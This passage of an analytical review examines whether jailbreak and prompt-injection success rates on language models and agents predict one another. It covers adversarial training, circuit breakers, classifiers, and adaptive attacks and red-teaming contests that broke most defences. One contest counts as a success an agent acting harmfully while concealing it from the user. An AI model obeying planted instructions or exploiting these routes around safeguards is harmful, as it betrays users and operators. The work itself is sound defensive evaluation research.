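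The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. Similar models also tend to come from the same company, which may have given them similar safety training.

An experiment by Angell and colleagues provides better evidence that similarity itself matters. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which made the two models' representations more alike. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked more often on the original, although the training data included none of the original's answers to harmful requests. So keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent an attacker from building a useful stand-in.

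Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models using only their answers to prompts. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, placed models with similar answers close together, and estimated a new model's attack success rate from those of its neighbours. Answers to harmless prompts worked about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts, which suggests that susceptibility depends partly on how a model behaves in general.

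In their best-known result, they used 50 prompts instead of 2,622 to find the most vulnerable quarter of models, and scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.25. But their method combined the neighbours' results with the new model's own success rate on the same 50 prompts, and gave that rate 84% of the weight. Compared with using the rate alone, adding the neighbours' results reduced the average error by about five percentage points with five prompts, and by only 0.3 points with 50.

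The 50 prompts also came from the same pool as the 2,622 whose success Helm and colleagues predicted. The experiment shows that a small sample of a test can replace the full test, but not that either would predict the success of an attack from outside the pool. A developer could therefore save money with this method but would learn nothing extra about hidden attacks.

### The same model in a different role

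The same attack on the same model can succeed more or less often depending on the text the model was given beforehand. Businesses usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role or tone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks for seven open-weight models without a system prompt. They reused these jailbreaks after instructing each model to adopt one of five personality traits. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on four of the models for an attack guided by the model's word probabilities.

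| Model | No role | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |

Without a role, Llama-2-7B looks more resistant than Llama-2-13B, but the order reverses for three of the five traits. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally weak without a role, yet one role reduces the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 38%. Each figure comes from 50 requests and has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so the small differences may be noise, but a change from 2% to 58% is too large to be noise.

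Park and colleagues report that, in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one role made the attack more successful than no role. Chance could produce a similar count. If the six conditions (five roles and no role) were interchangeable, one of the roles would have the highest rate in about five-sixths of the combinations, or 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the changes is better evidence that roles matter, especially because the attacks had been tuned for the condition without a role.

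The traits' effects varied. Conscientiousness raised this attack's success on Llama-2-7B by 56 points but raised another attack's success on the same model by only four. Fifteen everyday role prompts from a public collection also changed this attack's success on Llama-2-13B, with effects ranging from a 10-point drop to a 50-point rise.

Without a jailbreak, every model refused every harmful request in all six conditions. Testing with plain requests would therefore not have shown that a role had made Llama-2-7B much more vulnerable, even though such requests ranked models well for Beyer and colleagues. A larger set of requests might have revealed a small difference. But a developer who sells one model to many businesses would have to repeat the test with each business's actual system prompt, since a result obtained without a system prompt may not apply to any of them.

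### Which kinds of prediction carry over?

The best-supported finding outside the experiments of Che and colleagues is that different attacks rank models in a similar order. Beyer and colleagues found this across six families, and Franco found it for commercial models even though the attacks differed greatly in strength. Both results are averages over hundreds or thousands of requests. The order was much less dependable for a single attack, a particular subject or a model with a new role. A developer can reasonably use a quick test to decide which of several models to examine first, but shouldn't release the model that does best on that basis.

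Linear correlation carries over less well, because the relation between a weak attack's success rate and a strong one's curves as the strong one approaches 100%. An evaluator can estimate that curve from older models but still has to assume that a new model follows it. One unusual weakness can put a model far from where its other results would place it, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B.

Prompts transfer between models often enough to help attackers, particularly when the models are similar. But results on one model are a weak basis for ranking attacks on another, because the best template usually differed between models, even when both were trained on the same data.

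There is least evidence that one attack can give a conservative estimate of how well others will succeed. Plain requests and fixed templates greatly underestimated stronger attacks, as expected, and a search that never succeeded on GPT-5.1 gave no indication that another attack would reach 94%. None of these researchers compared prompts with adversarial fine-tuning, the only method that usually gave an upper estimate in Che and colleagues' work. GPT-OSS-120B would be a good model for that comparison because its weights are public. A researcher could fine-tune it and check whether the success rate matched or exceeded the 82% achieved by the most successful prompt attack.

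## Do defences trained against some attacks resist others?

Developers measure how often an attack succeeds and also train models to resist it. After this training, the attack's success rate may no longer predict how often other attacks succeed.

Suppose attack A adds a string of nonsense to a harmful request, and attack B hides the request in a story. A model trained to refuse A's prompts could learn to recognise the dangerous subject, or to refuse anything that contains nonsense. Either would stop A, but only the first would help against B. In the invented figures below, P and Q started as copies of one model and went through the same training against A, but P happened to learn one and Q the other. R is a different model with no training against A.

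| Model | What it learned | A before (%) | A after (%) | B before (%) | B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | To refuse nonsense | 60 | 4 | 50 | 48 |
| Q | To refuse dangerous requests | 60 | 6 | 50 | 9 |
| R | Nothing new | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 |

Before the training, B succeeded five-sixths as often as A on every model. An evaluator who applied that ratio afterwards would expect B to succeed in about 3% of attempts on P and 5% on Q. Her estimate would be nearly right for Q but 45 percentage points too low for P. She would also pick P as the most resistant of the three models, although B succeeds on it most often. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example would have the same problem if some applicants had practised with the blocks at home.

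After the training, A succeeds about equally often on P and Q, so the evaluator can tell them apart only with an attack that the developer left out.

### Which image attacks carried over

Researchers first tested this on image classifiers. Kang, Sun and colleagues compared five ways of altering a picture in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). One limits how far any single pixel may change, two limit the total change in different ways, one alters the picture's compressed form, and one, elastic warping, shifts parts of the picture around. They trained classifiers against each type at several strengths, then tested every classifier on all five types at six or seven strengths each, for a total of 32 attacks.

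Training against elastic warping carried over worst to other attacks. Training against strong warping generally made classifiers better at resisting strong warping but worse at resisting all four other types. Training against L2, one of the total-change attacks, carried over best. Compared with training against the single-pixel attack, it gave slightly lower accuracy on that attack but higher accuracy on all the others. Kang and colleagues add that a test at one strength can miss such effects, since the harm from elastic training appeared only when they tested a range of strengths.

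The training attack also determined whether the known attack remained a good predictor. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, scores on the known and held-out attacks correlated at only 0.34 for classifiers trained against the single-pixel attack. The results for L2 training look quite different on the same scale and with the same six held-out attacks.

| Size of change allowed in training | 150 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
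|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the known attack (L2) | 49.4 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 88.5 | 87.7 |
| Average score on six held-out attacks | 27.1 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 50.5 |

Here the correlation is almost exactly 1 across all six models. Among the held-out attacks, the training helped against the other total-change attack, which is closely related to L2, and also against warping and simulated snow, which are not. It helped little against simulated fog. An attack used in training can therefore still predict the success of other attacks, but a developer who ran only the known attack would have seen scores rise similarly in both cases.

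Training against a second attack did not solve the problem. Classifiers trained against both L2 and the single-pixel attack reached a held-out score of 50.9 at best, compared with 50.7 for L2 alone, and training them took twice as much computation. Training against the single-pixel attack and warping together also worked poorly.

Sometimes a defence cannot resist two attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple artificial task in which each picture contains one strong clue to the right answer and many faint ones. Small changes to every value can cancel the faint clues but barely affect the strong one, so a classifier resists this attack by relying on the strong clue. Shifting the picture slightly can hide the strong clue among the faint ones, so resisting shifts means ignoring the places where the strong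 clue might be. These strategies conflict, so no classifier can resist both attacks well. The proof applies only to this task, but it shows that when a defence trained against one attack fails against another, the training need not be at fault.

### HarmBench's trained defence

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced a defence called R2D2 along with its collection of harmful requests. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training for language models. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeatedly improves some of them against the current version of the model, using a gradient-guided search called GCG. It then trains the model to be less likely to comply with those prompts and more likely to give a fixed refusal. Updating the prompts matters because the model would soon learn to resist a fixed list.

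GCG was the only attack used in training. The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which other developers built from the same base model without R2D2.

| Attack | Success on Zephyr (%) | Success with R2D2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the training attack | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Six variants and close relatives of GCG (average) | 62.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| Plain requests | about 65 | 14.2 |
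| Persuasive rewording | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| Prompts that a second model writes from examples | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| Prompts that a second model repeatedly revises (PAIR) | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| The same, with a branching search (TAP) | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack. Variants of GCG almost stopped working, but the success rate of TAP, an attack from a different family, fell by less than six percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train against several diverse attacks. The experiments on images support using diverse attacks, because adding a second, similar attack to the training gained almost nothing.

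The large fall in the success of hand-written jailbreaks could reflect carry-over to a new family of attacks, or just the effect of learning to refuse. Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of plain requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse, and ordinary refusal training might have stopped many of the hand-written jailbreaks too. Separating the two effects would require a third model, trained to refuse the same requests without any attack added.

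After the training, GCG's success rates were badly misleading about how R2D2 compared with other models. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against Llama 2 7B, about six times its rate against R2D2, but TAP succeeded on 9.3% against Llama 2 7B and 60.8% against R2D2. Across the 18 other models for which Mazeika and colleagues report both attacks, the success rates of GCG and TAP have a Pearson correlation of 0.85. Adding R2D2 lowers it to 0.52.

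That comparison overstates how well GCG predicted the other attack's success, because three of the 18 models belong to the Llama 2 family, which resisted both attacks unusually well. Among the other 15, the correlation is only 0.16. Even before anyone trained against GCG, its results distinguished Llama 2 from the rest but were little guide to how the remaining models ranked against the other attack.

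Averaging over many attacks doesn't necessarily correct for this. Across 16 attacks, the average success rate is 18.9% against R2D2 and 34.0% against the chat model Qwen 7B. However, seven of the 16 are GCG or related attacks. On the other nine, the averages are 31.4% for R2D2 and 34.2% for Qwen, so most of R2D2's advantage disappears.

### Training against changes inside the model

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid learning the surface features of an attack by leaving the input alone. During training, an attacker changes the model's activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe the two methods with nearly the same formula. Both choose the model's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over the training examples:

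ordinary adversarial training: the largest value, over all allowed δ, of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

latent adversarial training: the largest value, over all allowed δ, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here x is the input, y the right answer, f the model's early layers and g its later ones. The loss measures how wrong the answer is, and δ is a change of limited size. In the first line the attacker changes the input, and in the second the attacker changes the early layers' output. Many different inputs may lead to similar activations, so training against one harmful pattern of activations could protect the model from inputs that nobody has found. The attacker can also produce activations that no real input would cause, which makes the training harder than necessary but leaves fewer gaps in the defence.

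Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 attacks from the collection of Kaufmann and colleagues. They left out the attacks most like the one used in ordinary adversarial training, so the 18 came from new families. For many versions of each defence, they plotted accuracy on normal pictures against accuracy under attack, then measured the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most versions with ordinary adversarial training resisted the 18 attacks less well than the classifier had before the training.

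The choice of layer may have made latent training look somewhat better than it was. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked the one that gave good accuracy both normally and under attack. If they measured accuracy under attack with the held-out attacks, they partly tuned the defence to the attacks meant to test it. Ordinary adversarial training had no layer to choose, so it could not have benefited in this way.

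Results on text were weaker. One experiment used a program that detects descriptions of injuries. On deceptive examples written by people, latent training improved the corresponding area by only 1.1% more than training against changes to the text's numerical representation. The researchers also trained a chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, to stop producing undesirable text. Latent training did better than the other method on one dataset and about equally well on the other. They did not test whether it would stop jailbreaks.

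Their attacker made the model's answers as wrong as possible, without aiming for any particular error. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours. Researchers have since used latent training in chat models for refusal and unlearning, and Che and colleagues included examples of each.

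In these experiments, adding latent training to the unlearning method RMU did not provide the extra protection it was supposed to. Attacks drew more correct answers to the biology questions from the version with latent training, by five percentage points for the best published prompt attack and seven for the best tampering attack. Latent training may not have caused this difference, because the comparison uses the best checkpoint from a single training run of each version.

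The refusal model withstood the published single-message attacks much better than it withstood Cascade, the undisclosed multi-turn attack. So latent training had protected it fairly well against new kinds of single-message prompt, but much less against a new multi-turn attack.

### Circuit breakers and longer conversations

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also act on activations. The main version, representation rerouting, had the highest unlearning score in the experiments of Che and colleagues. When the model processes a harmful subject, its activations point in a particular direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The training turns them at right angles to that direction, so later layers no longer receive the information they need to continue. A model with this defence may respond to a harmful request with text that seems random.

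The training targets the harmful subject rather than the wording of an attack, so it should stop any prompt that leads the model into the same internal state. Single prompts rarely worked on Che and colleagues' unlearned model or on the Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues tested, which apparently had this defence. But fine-tuning still brought back most of the unlearned knowledge.

Circuit breakers then failed against people who attacked over several turns, as Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). This was a new family of attack, because the familiar tests had used one message at a time. Both the human attacker and the longer conversation may have helped. A person can notice what nearly worked and adjust, and a conversation can approach a subject gradually, perhaps without any single message producing the internal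 state that the training diverts. Researchers could test which mattered more by limiting people to one message or by having a program conduct the conversation. Cascade, a program that attacks over several turns, succeeded against latent training. This suggests that several turns can be enough without a person, although Cascade may simply be a stronger attack.

### Learning from each new attack

A developer can also accept that some new attacks will succeed and try to limit how long they work. In rapid response, the developer collects a few examples of a new attack, generates more like them, and trains a filter to block the whole group. A test of this approach should report separately how well the updated filter blocks further variants of the new attack and how well it blocks attacks from unrelated families. Success on variants shows that a few examples are enough to learn to block one attack,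 but it does not show whether the defence will resist the next one before anyone has collected examples of it.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a related defence that stores lessons outside the model, leaving its weights unchanged. The defence starts with an empty memory and adds written safety rules based on the jailbreak attempts that arrive among ordinary requests. The model consults these rules when it answers later requests. A general rule could cover several attack families if they share a component, such as a false claim of authority, while a narrow rule would cover only rewordings of one prompt.

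The average success rate can be misleading for any defence that learns from attacks as they happen. Suppose attackers use ten unrelated families of attack and make ten attempts with each. The defence blocks a family completely after that family's first success, but has no protection against new families. Ten of the 100 attempts succeed, an average of 10%. With 100 attempts per family, the average would fall to 1%, although the defence would be no better and the first attempt with every family would still succeed. A developer who worries about a single dangerous answer needs the success rate for each family's first attempt, and should also ask how the defence detects that an attack has succeeded.

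### Training without the attack

If the problem comes from learning the features of particular attacks, a developer could train without attacks. Work on images gave this idea some early support. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a classifier trained on random mixtures of ordinary picture edits scored 23.2 on the six held-out attacks, compared with 13.2 for one trained without the edits. Training against L2 attacks gave a much higher score than either, but it reduced accuracy on normal pictures by about ten points, while the random edits did not reduce it.

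*AttentionSwitch* (2026) directly compares versions of a language-model defence trained on different harmful examples. The defence selects a few of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one, and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each. The table shows how each version performed.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, average (%) | Ordinary requests answered (%) | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused (%) |
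|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Hand-written jailbreaks and GCG were both new to the version trained only on plain requests, but it still rejected almost exactly as many attacks as the version trained on all three types. The version trained only on hand-written jailbreaks rejected the most attacks, but it also refused slightly more ordinary requests, so it may just have been stricter.

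These results are much better than R2D2's, but a defence can average near 97% and still have a weakness like R2D2's. If ten attacks counted equally, an average of 96.44% could mean that the defence rejected nine every time and the tenth only 64% of the time. The averages support the claim that training on plain requests is enough for most attacks. The success rate of the most successful held-out attack family would better test whether it is enough for all of them.

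*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) goes further by assuming that the defender has no example jailbreaks and doesn't know what type to expect. Its detector uses the outputs of the model's intermediate layers, with a small set of harmless and openly harmful prompts for reference. Every jailbreak family is therefore new to the detector, but the subjects of the requests may be familiar. The paper suggests taking reference prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and its test attacks also come from AdvBench, so a detector might recognise the requests despite their disguise. A stricter test would disguise requests on subjects missing from the reference set.

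The paper counts an attack as successful only if it both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection, and calculates this as:

evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − share of attacks detected)

If 60 of 100 prompts jailbreak the model and the detector catches 90 of the 100, multiplying the jailbreak rate by the detector's miss rate gives 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. This assumes that the prompts the detector misses are no more likely to jailbreak the model than the rest. If all ten missed prompts were among the 60 that worked, the real figure would be 10%. With a new family of attacks, evaluators should count the prompts that both jailbreak the model and evade the detector instead of multiplying two averages.

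Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters around a model, and their training also starts from the subject matter. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then use it to generate many training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier can stop harmful text whatever prompt produced it. The paper reports that it counters many common jailbreaks, including GCG and attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of compliance. These two attacks belong to different families, but the developers knew about both, so neither was hidden from them.

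A filter that doesn't depend on the form of an attack can still miss some attacks. The first system checked answers without the questions that prompted them, and a harmful answer may look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that checks the whole exchange. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations assist both. The system refused 0.05% of requests in real use.

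Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a harder test than a fixed list of published jailbreaks because people can invent methods and change them as they go. But 1,700 hours is about ten months of full-time work for one person, and the public could spend that much time on a widely used model in a day.

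The result also sets a high bar for success, since an attack counted only if it answered all eight questions in full. That is a sensible standard for a developer who wants to stop an attacker from getting help with every step of a long project. But Perez and Sharma's headline result doesn't measure how often a user who needs only one dangerous answer would get it, and an evaluator couldn't use it to predict that rate.

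## What happens when the attacker studies the defence first?

The red teamers who attacked Anthropic's second set of classifiers could see what had failed and try something else. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it was designed or tuned against the defence being tested. The success of an adaptive attack is harder to predict than that of a fixed attack that the organiser hides from the defender.

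Suppose 100 attacks exist and a new defence stops 95 of them. If an organiser hides one of the 100 at random, it has a 95% chance of failing, and an evaluator who has seen many known attacks fail will usually be right to predict that the hidden one will too. An attacker who tries 20 of the 100 at random has a 68% chance of including at least one that works. An attacker who has studied the defence and understands it may pick one of the five straight away, or invent a new attack.

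The evaluator has accurate records of attacks that people chose without regard to this defence. The adaptive attacker chooses his attack after studying the defence, so it doesn't come from the population that her records sample. Running more fixed attacks would make her estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this. She also has to forecast the attacker's skill and budget, because teams that differ in these can get very different results against the same defence.

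### A precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had already run into this problem. Almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether defences that came with such tests were sound. They chose thirteen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and defeated them all, reducing accuracy substantially below what the designers had claimed.

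Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools, but no single strategy would have worked against every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists two similar earlier rounds, in which attackers evaded ten detection methods and then broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference.

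In these thirteen cases, the designers' adaptive attacks did not reliably predict how well outsiders' attacks would do. An evaluator can't assume that a defence will withstand outsiders because the developer's report describes its tests as "adaptive".

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to send money or delete files.

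The defences' designers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of prompts or general-purpose attacks with small computing budgets, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, search by a language model that revises earlier attempts, and human attackers. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to working. Nasr and colleagues also gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

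For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best and checked the successes by hand. The table gives the results for the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, about 90% or more for three |
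| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; for the other, over 80% accuracy in making the model do a different task |

Some of these results can be compared directly with the designers' figures. One model trained to resist prompt injection had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a public test for agents. The adaptive search reached 96% on tasks from the same test. It also broke circuit breakers every time, although single prompts had rarely broken them in Che and colleagues' experiments.

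Results for one of the secret-based defences show roughly how much an attacker gains from studying the design. On a Llama model, the search succeeded against this defence in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker knew the full design. Most of the success therefore came from trying attacks, observing the results and revising, rather than from knowing the design.

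When choosing the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. They did so because planted instructions can't change an existing plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can do only a limited range of tasks. The researchers also gave the attackers plenty of computing power when measuring success rates, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was.

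More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). An evaluator who assumed that people could succeed only where the search did would have been wrong in the other nine.

The comparison was uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and only one of them, with a success rate of 75%, did better than the search. Much of the gap therefore comes from the number and variety of attackers, which a developer of a public product will also face.

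The participants didn't know that the models might have extra defences. They had no description of the design, but they adapted to what they saw. A developer therefore can't count on keeping a defence's workings secret to prevent adaptation.

### New attacks on held-out tasks

A smaller test shows how far an attacker can improve on known methods by preparing for one model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes tests of agents that ran only on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models did, and much better than its predecessor.

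Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, which simulates office software. They then tested the attacks on other tasks from the same environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

CAISI held out the tasks but used the same model throughout. The result therefore shows that an attacker who has practised on a model doesn't need to know what its user will ask for, but not how well the attacks would work on another model. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments (Travel, Slack and Banking), which the red team hadn't used to develop them, so the attacker may not need to know much about the setting either.

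A blue team relying on the best known attack would have underestimated the attack success rate by 70 percentage points, on a model that looked unusually strong. With only one model, the experiment can't show whether the ranking was wrong too. The older version might have done even worse against attackers who had prepared for it.

CAISI also repeated attacks across five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so an evaluator who assumed independence would have overestimated the effect of repetition alone. Some cases must have resisted the same attack repeatedly, and an attacker would have to change the attack to succeed in them.

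### Two public competitions

Contests let hundreds of people change their attacks at the same time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that the company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including a medical office and a pharmacy supplier. Over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants got every model to show every type of unwanted behaviour they targeted.

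Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 12.7% when they counted sessions instead of single attempts. The rate was 27.1% for instructions planted in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, after participants had practised for weeks on other models, and the researchers warn that this may have raised its measured rate. The order in which models are tested doesn't affect the results of a fixed attack, but it can affect the results of human attackers because they improve with practice.

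After the contest, the researchers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. Trying one attack per behaviour produced rule violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Attacks devised for particular models were therefore a strong fixed test for others, at least for models of the same period.

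*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that used only planted instructions. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in almost all scenarios, its final answer did not reveal this to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

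Participants broke Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. As in the contest with frozen defences, a low success rate per attempt did not reliably predict whether anyone would eventually succeed.

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their wording, and one template succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in this group. These successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those models and scenarios, so they don't show that the template would work against every model in every scenario. The next most widespread template covered eight scenarios.

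Other attacks hardly transferred. The researchers published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, but failed on all the closed models (those whose weights are private). The researchers appear to have released these attacks because they failed on the closed models, so the number doesn't show how often attacks on Qwen fail elsewhere.

The direction of transfer was more consistent. The 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Part of this difference may come from the scenarios. The attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the minority of scenarios where anyone had broken it, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks within each scenario would show how much of the difference comes from the scenarios.

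CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. If it holds, an evaluator can use attacks on a strong model to find weaknesses in weaker ones, but attacks that worked on last year's models may reveal little about a stronger successor. Fixed tests would then be least informative about the strongest models, which developers most want to assess.

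### Do models keep the same order?

A fixed attack could succeed far less often than an adaptive one and still rank models in the same order. Nasr and colleagues ran both AgentDojo's standard attack and their own search on the same four models, which allows a small check of this. They tested each model without added protection and with each of seven defences. The table averages the eight results for each model.

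| Model | Standard attack (%) | Adaptive search (%) | Median queries to first success, no added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 26.4 | 91.3 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 91.0 | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 3.0 | 89.1 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.0 | 65.4 | 58 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But only GPT-5 Mini clearly differs from the others under the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign is a version of the same Llama model with extra training against prompt injection. This training cut the standard attack's success by almost nine-tenths, but cut the adaptive search's success by about two percentage points. A customer who chose MetaSecAlign for its score on the standard attack would have gained very little protection against a persistent attacker, although the search needed more queries.

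The ranking of the defences changed more between the two attacks. When we average over the four models, the two rankings of the seven defences have a rank correlation of only 0.35. PIGuard, a filter, came first under both attacks, but it stopped agents from completing many ordinary tasks. Google's Model Armor tied for last under the standard attack and came second under the search. Each rate behind these averages comes from about 80 cases, so some of the reordering is noise.

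An evaluator learns even less from a score of zero. In 12 of the 32 combinations of model and defence, the standard attack never worked, while the search succeeded between 47% and 89% of the time. Such zeros can arise when an attack barely works even on an undefended model. In tests of *AutoDojo* (2026), a system that generates new prompt injections, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would seem nearly perfect.

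The later contest provides a larger but less independent comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, Claude models remained the most resistant, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest in the contest by a wide margin, but in the replay, attacks succeeded more often on Qwen (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). The contest and replay rankings were bound to agree to some extent, because the replayed attacks came from the contest and each model faced attacks that had already succeeded against it.

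Older Claude models were also the most resistant group in the spring 2025 contest, so a developer's record under adaptive attack may help predict how its next model will do in a similar contest. Neither comparison shows how well a set of attacks fixed before a contest would predict its outcome.

### When an adaptive attack fails

Sometimes the attacker adapts and does no better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent, a defence that operates outside the model, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The standard attack seems to have given a conservative estimate here, though the researchers tried only one adaptive attack, on one weak model, and warn that its low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

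*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, includes a similar warning. Its designers tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, and they limit their claims to fixed attacks. They are right to be cautious, because these failures don't show how the defence would perform against an adaptive attack that did receive reward.

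A failed attack is more informative when there is also a reason to expect failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

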